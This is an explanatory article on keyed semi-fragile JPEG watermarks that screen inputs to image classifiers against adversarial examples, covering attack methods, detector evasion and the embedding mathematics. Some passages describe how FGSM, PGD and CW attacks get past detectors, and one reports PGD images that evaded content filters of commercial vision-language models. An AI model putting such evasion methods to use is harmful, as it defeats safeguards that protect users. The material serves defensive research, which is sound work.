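# Keyed image watermarks that authenticate inputs to image classifiers

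## Why an image is marked before it reaches a classifier

A keyed image watermark is a string of secret bits that a trusted device, such as a camera, writes into a picture by altering it too slightly for a viewer to notice. A program that holds the same secret key can later read the bits and count how many have changed. This program can screen pictures for an image classifier (software that assigns a picture to a category, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat") by passing on only those whose bits are intact. Sun and Yang (2021), in *A Watermarking-Based Framework for Protecting Deep Image Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks*, built a complete system of this kind and tested it on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

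### Small changes that mislead a classifier

The gate is meant to stop adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of GoogLeNet, a leading network at the time, by shifting each input value by 0.007. On that network's scale, this is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

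Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for tiny changes to many inputs to add up to a large change in the output. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, moving every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the output by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with $n$ while the change to each input stays the same size, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

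This gives a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss that training minimised, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the correct label. The attacker finds which direction of change in each pixel value increases the classifier's error, then changes all the values by $\epsilon$ at once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind from a random starting point, and brings the image back within the permitted distance whenever a step takes it too far. PGD takes more computation and is the stronger attack.

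The third attack, CW, is named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who published it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). While FGSM and PGD work within a fixed limit on the change, CW searches for the smallest change that works by minimising $\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x')$. The first term is the squared distance from the original picture. The second falls as the score of the attacker's chosen class overtakes all the others, and $\kappa$ sets how large a lead the attacker wants. With $\kappa = 0$, a minimal lead is enough, so the picture hardly changes, which makes the attack difficult for any detector, whether or not it uses a watermark.

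Nobody has fixed the vulnerability of image models to adversarial examples. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used ordinary PGD to alter pictures against freely available CLIP models, which match pictures to text. They then gave the altered pictures to commercial systems whose internals they could not inspect, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or evade a content filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six systems.

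### Detectors that work without a key

Because classifiers are hard to make robust, many researchers have tried the seemingly easier task of screening inputs for traces of tampering, without changing the classifier. Such a detector can usually use only the image and a network's response to it.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors and defeated all of them. They considered three attackers: one who does not know there is a detector, one who knows its design and how it was trained but has no access to the trained detector, and one who also knows its parameters. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than advertised even against the first attacker. Against the third, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

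In one case, Grosse and colleagues retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra output class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of examples made with Carlini and Wagner's (CW) attack when the attacker ignored the extra class. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained network, including the extra class. The attack succeeded every time, and the average distance between the original and altered pictures rose only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. The network had learned to recognise what existing attacks produced, but an attacker who can compute the detector's output can also optimise the altered picture so that the detector accepts it.

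Theory also gives a reason to distrust impressive detection results. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to all changes of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to all changes of size $\epsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker has changed an image by at most $\epsilon/2$ and the detector rejects the result. The new classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the rejected one for an image that the detector accepts. The original is one such image. Any other it finds lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, so if the detector is as robust as claimed, that image also has the right label. The search is too slow to be practical, but the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. He applied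 this reasoning to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, though none of the papers had claimed to have one.

More recent results are better in some cases, though much depends on the attacker's goal. *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* (2025) reviews one detector that compares the classifier's output before and after smoothing the image, which handles weak attacks but struggles with strong ones, and another, adapted from methods for finding hidden messages, that loses accuracy when the attack is weak. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) retested a detector named AmI and found that it could not detect CW examples at its default setting.

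*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports the best detection rate. Its detector for CLIP caught between 99.48% and 100% of successful attacks across five attack settings and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. Those attacks targeted only the classifier, so the result is comparable to the 98.5% from 2017, which was measured before anyone attacked the detector. It doesn't measure how well the CLIP detector would do against attacks that target the detector.

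*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four common detection scores, including the classifier's own confidence, with an attack aimed at each, and 97% to 100% of the altered pictures got through. The paper's own detector, a second network trained on attacks against itself, did better, letting through 51% to 58% when the attack limited the largest change to any pixel value. With a CW-style attack, which limits the overall distance from the original picture instead, it let through from 38% on one dataset to 96% on another. It also rejected about 5% of clean pictures.

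The strongest counterexample is *USAD* (2026), in which Zhou, Tian and colleagues test whether a batch of incoming pictures differs statistically from a reference set of clean ones. Batches of ten were enough to detect an attack of moderate size almost every time, and the method withstood an adaptive attack that they designed for it. However, an alarm applies to the whole batch, which may mix clean and altered pictures, and a harmless shift in the incoming pictures can also set it off. This is not much help to a camera that has to act on the one sign in front of it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which proposes its own mathematical guarantee, can therefore still describe the established methods as "routinely bypassed by adaptive adversaries".

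### What a shared secret changes

Sun and Yang conclude from this record that if adversarial changes have no common pattern, looking for one is the wrong approach. Their detector needs no model of what an attack looks like. It reads the bits in the picture, compares them with the bits that the trusted device wrote, and rejects the picture if too many are wrong. The comparison is the same whether the attack is FGSM, CW or one developed later.

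The secret key also rules out a method that worked well for Carlini and Wagner. Their attacker with limited knowledge, who could not obtain the trained detector, trained a substitute on similar data and attacked that. This can work because networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Randomly chosen keys, however, are unrelated, so an attacker who writes the watermarking program from its published description and runs it with their own key learns nothing about which bits are where in someone else's image.

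Keyed watermarking gets around Tramèr's theorem in a sense, by settling for a weaker guarantee. Tramèr's definition of robustness counts every altered image within the permitted distance, whether or not an attacker could find it. Some of those images will generally fool the classifier and leave the secret bits intact, so a watermark detector may score badly under that definition. The watermark still offers protection because the attacker doesn't know which images those are. As in most of cryptography, this protection is only as good as the secrecy of the key and the difficulty of finding such an image by guessing.

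The detector verifies only the watermark bits, so it misses any alteration that misleads the classifier but disturbs too few of them. The protection therefore depends heavily on where in the image the bits are embedded.

### From the camera to the classifier

Sun and Yang's design has four stages. First, an embedder on a trusted device takes the original image $x$ and the secret $S$, which comprises the key and the watermark bits, and produces the marked image $x_{wm} = \varphi(x, S)$. Only the marked image leaves the device. It then passes through an untrusted path, such as a network connection or a storage server, where it may be left unchanged, attacked, or put through permitted processing, which here means being saved again as a JPEG of reasonably high quality. Next, the detector, which also holds $S$, reads the bits and decides whether to accept the image. Finally, the classifier receives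 only the images that the detector accepts. The classifier needs no retraining and no access to the secret, and the same detector could be used with a different classifier.

The embedder and detector share the secret $S$, and no one between them has it. Sun and Yang distinguish attackers by what else they know. A black-box attacker knows neither the classifier nor the defence. A static attacker knows the classifier's architecture and parameters but doesn't know about the watermark. An adaptive attacker knows the classifier and the watermarking method, and lacks only $S$.

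The word "adaptive" means different things in different papers. Carlini and Wagner's fully informed attacker knows every parameter of the detector. The equivalent here would be an attacker who has the key, and the scheme has no defence against that, since anyone with the key can write valid bits into any picture. Sun and Yang's adaptive attacker is closer to Carlini and Wagner's intermediate attacker from 2017. It is fair to assume that the attacker knows the design but not the key, because a leaked key can be replaced, unlike a leaked design. However, this means that the two papers' "adaptive" results are not directly comparable.

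### Changes that the check cannot catch

This kind of watermark can only show whether an image changed between being marked and being read. Suppose someone puts a sticker on a road sign so that a car's classifier misreads it. The camera photographs the sign, sticker included, and marks the photograph. The photograph arrives unaltered, so the detector correctly accepts it as the one the camera took. The same happens if someone prints an adversarial image and holds it up to the lens. Zhang and colleagues point out that physical stickers and similar crude methods often get an attacker the same result as an invisible change to the pixels.

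The opposite error is equally inherent in the scheme. A picture from a device without an embedder carries no watermark, so the bits the detector reads from it are effectively random. About half of them will be wrong, and the detector will reject the picture even though nobody has altered it.

Both limits restrict where the method makes sense. Sun and Yang suggest quality-control cameras in factories and the cameras and sensors of self-driving cars, where one operator controls both the capture device and the classifier and can mark each image as it is captured. A social network is close to the worst case because its users upload pictures from millions of unmarked sources. In the attacks of Zhang and colleagues, the person who submits the picture is the attacker, so there is no trusted moment at which to mark it.

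### Kinds of watermark and the numbers inside a JPEG

Image watermarks differ in what they are supposed to survive. A robust watermark should outlast compression, cropping and attempts to remove it, which suits an owner who wants to prove a copyright. A fragile one should break at any change at all. In that respect it resembles a digital signature, a cryptographic seal on the exact file. A semi-fragile watermark is meant to survive permitted processing and to break under other changes, and it is the type that inspired Sun and Yang. (Model watermarking, which marks a neural network so that its owner can prove whose it is, is a different technique.)

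A semi-fragile watermark can be damaged to varying degrees. The bit error rate (BER) measures this damage as the share of watermark bits that the detector reads incorrectly, so 10 wrong bits in 1,000 give a BER of 0.01. The detector accepts an image if its BER does not exceed a set threshold. The BER should stay below this threshold after permitted processing and rise above it after an attack.

The way JPEG stores pictures determines whether one threshold can do both. JPEG first separates brightness from colour, then divides each resulting channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A discrete cosine transform (DCT) converts the 64 pixel values in a block into 64 DCT coefficients, each giving the strength of one spatial frequency. The first coefficient is proportional to the block's average level, the next ones describe broad gradations, and the last ones describe fine texture.

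Almost all of JPEG's loss comes from quantization, in which the encoder divides each coefficient by a quantization step and rounds to the nearest whole number. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 100 becomes 6 (from 6.25), and the decoder restores it as 96. Each frequency has its own step, and a quality factor between 1 and 100 sets them all. A lower factor means larger steps, a smaller file and a coarser picture.

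Rounding also hides small disturbances. If something moves that coefficient from 100 to 103, the stored number is still 6, but at 105 it becomes 7. A watermark stored in these whole numbers is therefore unaffected by slight shifts and changed by larger ones, which is roughly what a semi-fragile watermark needs. However, slight shifts made by an attacker also go undetected. Sun and Yang write each bit into the last binary digit of such a number, so a change of one step flips it.

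## Writing secret bits into a JPEG image

A watermark bit can reveal a change only to the coefficient that holds it. Each 8 by 8 block has 64 coefficients for brightness alone, and Sun and Yang write bits into four of them. They chose the positions by measuring which coefficients an attack changes most.

### Where attacks change an image

Sun and Yang ran FGSM with $\epsilon = 8$ (on the 0 to 255 pixel scale) and measured how it changed each of the 64 coefficients across 100,000 blocks of the luminance (brightness) channel. The average change was close to zero for every coefficient, but the standard deviation was much larger at low frequencies, particularly in the first 16 coefficients in zigzag order. JPEG uses this order to list a block's coefficients from coarse to fine, running back and forth along the diagonals of the 8 by 8 grid. The embedder may write only to those 16 positions.

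JPEG's DCT preserves the total squared size of a change. If an attack moves all 64 brightness values in a block up or down by 8, the coefficients therefore change by 8 on average (as a root mean square), or by 16 if the whole change lands in the first 16 coefficients. *Watermarking and Digital Signature Techniques for Multimedia Authentication and Copyright Protection* (Lin, 2000) lists quantization steps of 10 to 40 for these 16 coefficients at JPEG quality 50, with all but two below 20. By this rough calculation, the attack's changes are about as large as the steps, which is enough to flip bits.

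Another reason to write at low frequencies, which Sun and Yang don't mention, is that the quantization steps are smaller there. At high frequencies they reach 121, so a change has to be far larger to flip a bit.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) restricted attacks on ImageNet models to low frequencies. The restricted attacks were faster to generate and more likely to also fool other models, and defended models were about as vulnerable to them as undefended ones. This shows that low-frequency attacks work well, but the watermark also requires that attacks avoiding low frequencies work badly, and the evidence for that is mixed.

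Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of dataset. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) examined attacks on 200 images from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, and found the largest changes at middle and high frequencies. The measure probably exaggerates the high-frequency changes, because it divides each change by the original coefficient, and photographs tend to have small coefficients at high frequencies. However, *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) averaged the attack gradients instead and still found that the pattern depends heavily on the dataset, more than on the architecture or the type of attack. For ImageNet, the gradients were concentrated at low to middle frequencies.

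Which frequencies matter also depends on the model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but more on middle frequencies than the other two ImageNet models tested. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that attacks on CLIP drifted towards middle and high frequencies, nearly the opposite of what Sun and Yang found. An attack confined to low frequencies had to change pixel values by up to 16 to do the damage that a high-frequency attack did with changes of up to 2. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, succeeded 79% of the time when restricted to low frequencies and 82% when restricted to high ones.

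Most of these papers measure frequency across the whole picture, which is not quite the same as frequency within a block. The last of the 16 positions already describes fairly fine detail, a wave that rises and falls two and a half times across eight pixels. Even so, the newer results are a reason to repeat the measurement before using these positions to protect CLIP. The choice of positions looks sound for the convolutional ImageNet classifiers that Sun and Yang wanted to protect, at least against attackers who don't know about the watermark.

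An adaptive attacker knows about the watermark, and the list of 16 positions is part of the published method. The attacker can leave all the watermark bits intact by changing only the other 48 coefficients, or only the colour channels, where the embedder writes nothing. Sun and Yang's detector partly addresses this by passing a coarsely rounded version of the picture to the classifier, which can remove small changes that don't affect the bits.

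### Eighteen secret bits for every block

In each luminance block, the secret key picks 5 of the 16 positions. The first of the five is the reference, and the other four are carriers, which hold one watermark bit each. There are $\binom{16}{5} = 4368$ ways to pick 5 positions out of 16. Twelve bits can distinguish only 4,096 possibilities, so the key needs 13 bits per block. (This assumes that a fixed rule, such as taking the lowest frequency, determines which of the five comes first. A free choice of reference would give five times as many possibilities and require 15 bits.)

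The four watermark bits are also secret, as is a switch bit that controls how the embedder uses the reference. That makes $13 + 4 + 1 = 18$ secret bits per block. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels has 3,136 blocks, so it carries 12,544 watermark bits and needs a secret of 56,448 bits, or about 7 kilobytes. The detector needs the same secret, which makes it tempting to reuse one secret for many pictures, but reuse affects security.

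### Writing one bit

Let $d$ be the value of a carrier and $Q$ the quantization step that JPEG uses for that frequency at quality 50. The embedder first expresses the carrier as a whole number of these steps:

$$D = \left\lfloor \frac{d}{Q} \right\rceil$$

The brackets stand for rounding to the nearest whole number. The choice of quality 50 comes from JPEG's guidance. According to Lin's summary, pictures saved at quality 75 to 95 look the same as the original, and those saved at 50 to 75 are merely acceptable. An authentication system that tolerates compression down to quality 50 therefore covers the range that people are likely to find acceptable.

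Next, the embedder rounds the reference coefficient in the same way, with the quality-50 step for its own frequency, to get a whole number $D_{\text{ref}}$. It takes the reference bit $r$ from this number:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{D_{\text{ref}}}{2^{s+1}} \right\rfloor \bmod 2$$

Here $s$ is the switch bit, and the brackets mean rounding down. Halving a binary number and rounding down removes its last digit, so the formula gives the second-to-last digit of $D_{\text{ref}}$ if $s = 0$ and the third-to-last if $s = 1$.

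The embedder then combines the reference bit with the watermark bit $w$:

$$E = r \oplus w$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. So $E$ equals $w$ when $r$ is 0, and is the opposite of $w$ when $r$ is 1. The embedder writes $E$ in place of the last binary digit of $D$:

$$D' = 2\left\lfloor \frac{D}{2} \right\rfloor + E$$

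The carrier should now have the value $D'Q$. However, the JPEG file has its own quantization table, usually for a higher quality than 50, and can only store multiples of the steps in that table. If the file's step for this frequency is $q$, the embedder stores the whole number

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{D'Q}{q} \right\rceil$$

and a decoder will restore the coefficient as $nq$. The embedder repeats this for all four carriers in every luminance block. In Python, on a single 4.5 GHz processor, it took Sun and Yang about 0.3 seconds per picture.

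Lin had used the last bit in much the same way, but with a rule that disturbs the picture less. If the rounded number has the wrong last bit, Lin's embedder moves to the nearest whole number with the right one, so a coefficient never moves by more than one step. Sun and Yang's formula can only replace the last bit of the rounded number. For example, a coefficient of 5.6 steps rounds to 6, and if the last bit has to be 1, the formula gives 7, although 5 is closer. The coefficient can therefore move by up to one and a half steps, and the average squared error is 1.75 times Lin's.

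Even with the gentler rule, Lin found that changes could become visible in flat areas, where most coefficients are zero. One remedy was to store each bit as the XOR of the last bits of two coefficients, so that the embedder could alter whichever needed the smaller change. Sun and Yang also use XOR, but for security.

### Why the watermark bit is not stored directly

Writing $w$ itself into the last bit would be simpler, but Sun and Yang point out that keeping the positions secret would then hardly matter. An attacker who doesn't know which of the 16 coefficients are carriers can preserve the last bit of all 16. For example, if a coefficient in the marked image is 7 steps and the attack would make it 8, the attacker can keep it odd by using 9 instead, and the result is still close to the intended adversarial example.

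This no longer works with the reference bit, because the detector needs both $E$ and $r$ to recover $w$. An attacker who preserves only the last bits may still change $r$, which makes all four of the block's watermark bits wrong because they share that reference.

To avoid this, the attacker has to preserve $r$ too, without knowing which coefficient is the reference or whether its second-last or third-last digit counts. The attacker can do this safely by preserving the last three binary digits at all 16 positions. Different numbers with the same last three digits are at least 8 apart, so a coefficient of 7 steps can become 15 but nothing in between. If the attack would have changed it to 8, it goes back to 7, the nearest permitted value. Any change of less than four steps is lost in this way, and by the rough calculation above, FGSM with $\epsilon = 8$ typically changes a coefficient by only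 about one step.

The XOR mainly constrains the attacker much more tightly. It does little to hide $w$, which is a secret bit anyway.

If an attack changes both $r$ and the last bit of a carrier, the two errors cancel and the detector reads that watermark bit correctly. The reference is more sensitive to small changes than the carriers, because the embedder does not round it to a multiple of the quality-50 step. With a step of 12 and $s = 0$, a reference of 89 rounds to 7 steps and gives $r = 1$, while a reference of 91 rounds to 8 steps and gives $r = 0$. A tiny change to a reference near such a boundary can make all four bits wrong. This helps to expose attacks, but harmless recompression can cause the same errors.

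### Why the bit survives being saved

The embedder makes each carrier a multiple of the quality-50 step, then has to round it to a multiple of the file's own step. This second rounding could conceivably destroy the bit.

Sun and Yang rule this out with a lemma from *Semifragile watermarking for authenticating JPEG visual content* (Lin and Chang, 2000). If a coefficient $d$ is a whole-number multiple of $q_0$, then rounding it to the nearest multiple of a smaller step $q < q_0$, and rounding the result to the nearest multiple of $q_0$, always gives $d$ again.

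The proof is short. Rounding to a multiple of $q$ moves a number by at most half of $q$. If $\tilde d$ is the rounded value, then

$$|\tilde d - kq_0| \le \frac{q}{2} < \frac{q_0}{2}$$

$\tilde d$ is therefore less than $q_0/2$ away from $kq_0$. This makes $kq_0$ the nearest multiple of $q_0$, so the second rounding returns $kq_0$.

In the watermark, $q_0$ is the quality-50 step $Q$, $k$ is $D'$, and $q$ is the file's own step. When the detector rounds the stored coefficient to the nearest multiple of $Q$ again, it recovers $D'$ exactly, including its last bit.

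Lin and Chang first required $q_0$ to be larger than $q$, but Lin's thesis notes that equal steps also work. If $q = q_0$, the coefficient is already a multiple of $q$, so it doesn't change. The thesis also notes that the detector recovers the same number after any change smaller than half of $q_0$, whatever caused it.

Lin wanted to distinguish ordinary compression from edits such as replacing an object in the picture. Each embedded bit in that system records which of two blocks has the larger coefficient at a certain frequency, and the checking program compares this record with the picture it receives. Sun and Yang adopted the method of storing bits, but their watermark bits are unrelated to the picture.

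The lemma requires the file's own steps to be no larger than the quality-50 steps. Sun and Yang assume that they are smaller, which they say is true in many applications. The assumption is safe for most of their test data. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), a study of how compression misleads detectors of AI-generated images, reports that most ImageNet photographs have a quality factor of 96. With the standard tables, the step at that quality is 1 for 13 of the 16 positions, so the embedder's final rounding doesn't change the values at those positions.

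Heavy compression can destroy the secret bits. At quality 25, every quantization step is twice as large as at quality 50, so the file can only hold even multiples of the quality-50 step. The detector will therefore read the last bit of each coefficient as 0, whatever the embedder writes.

The guarantee also covers only one rounding, which the embedder's final step normally performs. Schlauweg, Palfner and colleagues (2005), in *The Achilles' Heel of JPEG-Based Image Authentication*, showed that two roundings in a row can move a coefficient to a different multiple, so the lemma alone doesn't prove that the bits survive when someone saves the marked picture again at another quality.

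It also doesn't cover conversion to pixels. Pixel values have to be whole numbers between 0 and 255, and rounding them changes the coefficients slightly. Lin's embedder dealt with this by rewriting a block until its bits survived the conversion. About 10% of blocks needed rewriting, most of them no more than twice, though Lin had no proof that the process always ends. Sun and Yang avoid the problem by writing the bits directly into the JPEG file's coefficients.

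### One coefficient from start to finish

Suppose a picture is saved at quality 86 and one carrier in a block has the value 69. This carrier's step is 11 at quality 50 and 3 in the file. The reference has the value 84 and a step of 12 at quality 50. The switch bit and the watermark bit are both 0.

The carrier is $69/11 = 6.27$ steps, so $D = 6$. The reference is $84/12 = 7$ steps, or 111 in binary. Its second-to-last digit is 1, so $r = 1$. The third-to-last digit is also 1, so the switch bit makes no difference here. This gives $E = 1 \oplus 0 = 1$ and $D' = 2 \cdot 3 + 1 = 7$.

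The carrier should therefore become $7 \cdot 11 = 77$, but the file can only store multiples of 3. The nearest is $78 = 3 \cdot 26$, so the embedder stores 26 where the original file had 23. When the detector divides 78 by 11, it gets 7.09, which rounds to 7. The last bit of 7 is 1, and $1 \oplus 1 = 0$, which is the embedded watermark bit.

Now suppose that an attack changes this carrier and leaves the reference alone:

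| Change | New value | Steps of 11 | Rounded | Last bit | Watermark bit read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 7.09 | 7 | 1 | 0 (correct) |
| +4 | 82 | 7.45 | 7 | 1 | 0 (correct) |
| +11 | 89 | 8.09 | 8 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| +22 | 100 | 9.09 | 9 | 1 | 0 (correct) |

If the attacker saves the picture with the same table as before, the last three values become 81, 90 and 99, and the detector reads the same bits.

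The change of 4 is too small to reach the next whole number. The change of 22 is twice as large as the one that flips the bit, but it leaves the bit correct because the last bit depends only on whether the number is odd or even. As the upward change grows, the bit is wrong from 5 to 15, correct from 16 to 26, wrong from 27, and so on.

Lin worked out what this alternation means for random changes. If a coefficient starts at an exact multiple of $Q$ and the change follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that the last bit flips is

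$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\left[\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{(2i+\tfrac12)\,Q}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)-\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{(2i+\tfrac32)\,Q}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\right]$$

The complementary error function, erfc, gives the probability that the change exceeds a certain size in either direction. Each term in the sum is therefore the probability of landing in one of the ranges where the bit is wrong. Sun and Yang found that FGSM's changes to the first coefficient roughly follow a normal distribution, so that model is reasonable for at least one of the 16 positions.

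With a step of 11, the probability of a flip is 0.6% for $\sigma = 2$, 17% for $\sigma = 4$ and 45% for $\sigma = 8$. It levels off at 50%, so even after a drastic change, a given bit is still correct about half the time. A single bit is therefore very weak evidence, and the detector has to count errors across the whole image.

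## Reading the bits back and accepting or rejecting the image

The detector repeats most of the embedder's arithmetic on the picture it receives. It needs the secret $S$ but not the original picture, and it works on the coefficients in the JPEG file. For each luminance block, it takes these steps:

1. Use the key to find the block's reference and its four carriers.
2. Multiply each stored whole number by the file's own step to get the coefficient $\hat d$, then express it in quality-50 steps, $\hat D = \lfloor \hat d / Q \rceil$.
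3. Take the last binary digit of each carrier's $\hat D$. This is $\hat E$.
4. Take $\hat r$ from the rounded reference, using the second-to-last or third-to-last digit, depending on the switch bit.
5. Combine the two to get the watermark bit, $\hat w = \hat E \oplus \hat r$.

The hats distinguish the values the detector reads from those the embedder wrote. If nothing has changed, the last step gives $(r \oplus w) \oplus r = w$, because XORing twice with the same bit cancels out.

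The detector then compares all $n$ bits with the ones in $S$:

$$\text{BER} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat w_i \oplus w_i)$$

The system accepts the image if the bit error rate (BER) is at most 0.01. Sun and Yang chose this threshold by experiment, and the average BER in their tests stayed below it after one or two recompressions.

### What the classifier receives

The detector rounds an accepted picture to quality-50 steps before the classifier receives it, but Sun and Yang's description leaves some doubt about how much of the picture is rounded. They describe rounding only the five coefficients that the key selects. If nothing else is rounded, an attacker's changes to the other 59 brightness coefficients and to the colour channels reach the classifier intact. Rounding the whole picture would be more like saving it again at quality 50.

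Rounding removes small changes most reliably at the carrier coefficients, because the embedder has already put them at or near a multiple of the step. Other coefficients can start anywhere between two multiples, so a small change usually disappears but sometimes pushes the coefficient over a rounding boundary and becomes a whole step. If the starting values are evenly spread, rounding doesn't alter the average size of the change. Rounding works better on fine texture, where most coefficients are close to zero and round to zero with or without the attack.

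### When zero false rejections are guaranteed

Sun and Yang describe their false rejection rate as "guaranteed" to be zero. This is true of a marked file that is unchanged since the embedder wrote it. The reference still has its original value, so $\hat r = r$, and Lin and Chang's lemma ensures that the carriers survive the embedder's final rounding to the file's own steps. Every bit is therefore correct, and the BER is 0.

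The guarantee does not cover resizing, which moves the picture's content to different blocks. The detector then reads coefficients unrelated to the embedded ones, and about half of the bits are wrong. Cropping a few pixels from the left edge has the same effect. Most classifiers need a fixed input size, so the detector has to check the picture before anything resizes it.

It also does not cover converting the file to pixels and back, which rounds and clips the pixel values. Rounding alone cannot cause a carrier to be misread if the carrier is exactly at a multiple of its quality-50 step. It changes each of the block's 64 brightness values by at most 0.5, so the total squared change is at most 16. The DCT preserves this total, so no coefficient can move by more than 4. A carrier would have to move by at least 5 to be misread, because the smallest quality-50 step among the 16 positions is 10.

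Clipping has no such limit. If the marked coefficients give a brightness of 270, the decoder clips it to 255, and the missing 15 affects many coefficients in the block. Converting to RGB and back adds more rounding, and the result can depend on the computer. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, found that differences in colour conversion between x86 and ARM machines changed some watermark bits. Reading the coefficients directly from the file avoids these errors.

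### Why recompression can flip a bit

Recompression adds a second rounding to the one the lemma covers. Sun and Yang don't work out how large the combined effect can be, but it follows easily from the lemma's proof.

Suppose the embedder wants a carrier to have the value $kq_0$, where $q_0$ is the quality-50 step. Rounding to the file's step $q_1$ moves it by at most $q_1/2$, and recompression with step $q_2$ moves the result by at most $q_2/2$. For the final value $x$,

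$$|x - kq_0| \le \frac{q_1 + q_2}{2}$$

The detector reads $k$ correctly if the total shift is less than $q_0/2$. The bit is therefore certain to survive only if $q_1 + q_2 < q_0$.

A carrier with a quality-50 step of 11 and a target value of 66, or 6 steps, can be misread after two compressions. Saving the file at quality 68 uses a step of 7 for this coefficient and stores 63. Recompressing it at quality 55 uses a step of 10 and changes 63 to 60. The detector divides 60 by 11, gets 5.45 and reads 5 instead of 6, so the last bit is wrong. Both compression steps are smaller than 11, as the lemma requires, but they add up to 17.

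With the standard JPEG tables, the step at quality $F$ is about $2 - F/50$ times the quality-50 step, for $F$ of 50 or more. The condition $q_1 + q_2 < q_0$ therefore requires the two quality factors to add up to more than about 150. A typical ImageNet file of quality 96 needs a next quality above only about 54, while a file saved at 75 needs one above 75. Each further recompression adds 100 to the required total, so three roundings need quality factors that average more than 83.

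A carrier that breaks this rule often still reads back correctly, because the shifts can be smaller than the maximum or cancel out. If the second step in the example had been 8, the value would have gone from 63 to 64, which still reads as 6. But Schlauweg and colleagues found failures in real photographs. They took two blocks whose average-level coefficients were 28 and 29 quality-50 steps. When they saved the picture at quality 67 and then at 62, the two numbers swapped. The step for that coefficient is 16 at quality 50, 11 at quality 67 and 12 at quality 62. In their wider tests, most errors were exactly one step, which always flips the last bit.

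The lemma doesn't protect the unrounded reference against even one rounding. By a rough calculation, if reference values were evenly spread, recompression at a random quality between 50 and 99 would change $r$, and with it all four watermark bits, in about 5% of blocks. Sun and Yang measured a far lower average BER after one recompression, which suggests that their program may round the reference too. Anyone building the system should round it, since this gives the reference the same protection as the carriers.

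### The threshold as a statistical test

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 blocks and carries 3,136 watermark bits. The detector accepts the picture if at most 31 bits are wrong and rejects it otherwise. Sun and Yang don't calculate how likely a picture is to pass by chance, but readers can calculate this from their published numbers.

If a picture has no watermark, each bit should match with probability one half. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, give the standard formula for this situation, which adds up the probabilities of every acceptable number of errors. For $n$ bits and a threshold $t$, it is

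$$P = \sum_{k \le tn} \binom{n}{k} 2^{-n} \le 2^{-n(1-h(t))}$$

Here $h(t) = -t\log_2 t - (1-t)\log_2(1-t)$ is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability $t$. It rises from 0 at $t = 0$ to 1 at $t = 1/2$.

The bound comes from counting the patterns with at most $tn$ errors, where $t$ is at most one half. If each bit were wrong with probability $t$ instead of one half, each such pattern would have probability at least $2^{-nh(t)}$. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so there are at most $2^{nh(t)}$ such patterns. With truly random bits, all $2^n$ patterns are equally likely, so dividing by $2^n$ gives the bound.

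For $t = 0.01$, $h(t)$ is about 0.081, so the chance that 3,136 random bits pass is below $2^{-2882}$, or less than 1 in $10^{867}$.

This threshold is far stricter than necessary for recognising unmarked pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues, who test watermarks that record where a picture came from, set their threshold so that the chance of a false match is at most one in a million. With 3,136 bits, that would allow about 1,430 errors, or nearly 46%. Sun and Yang's threshold is much lower because their system also has to detect slight damage to a watermarked picture.

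### When the bits are not independent

The formula treats the bits as independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, but detectors often break this assumption. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) examined the audio watermark WavMark with a hidden message of all zeros and concluded that the theoretical guarantee is "not valid in practice". By contrast, *LaWa* (2024), which writes 48 bits into AI-generated pictures, averaged over 100 random messages and found fewer false matches than the formula predicts when the detector required more than 33 matching bits.

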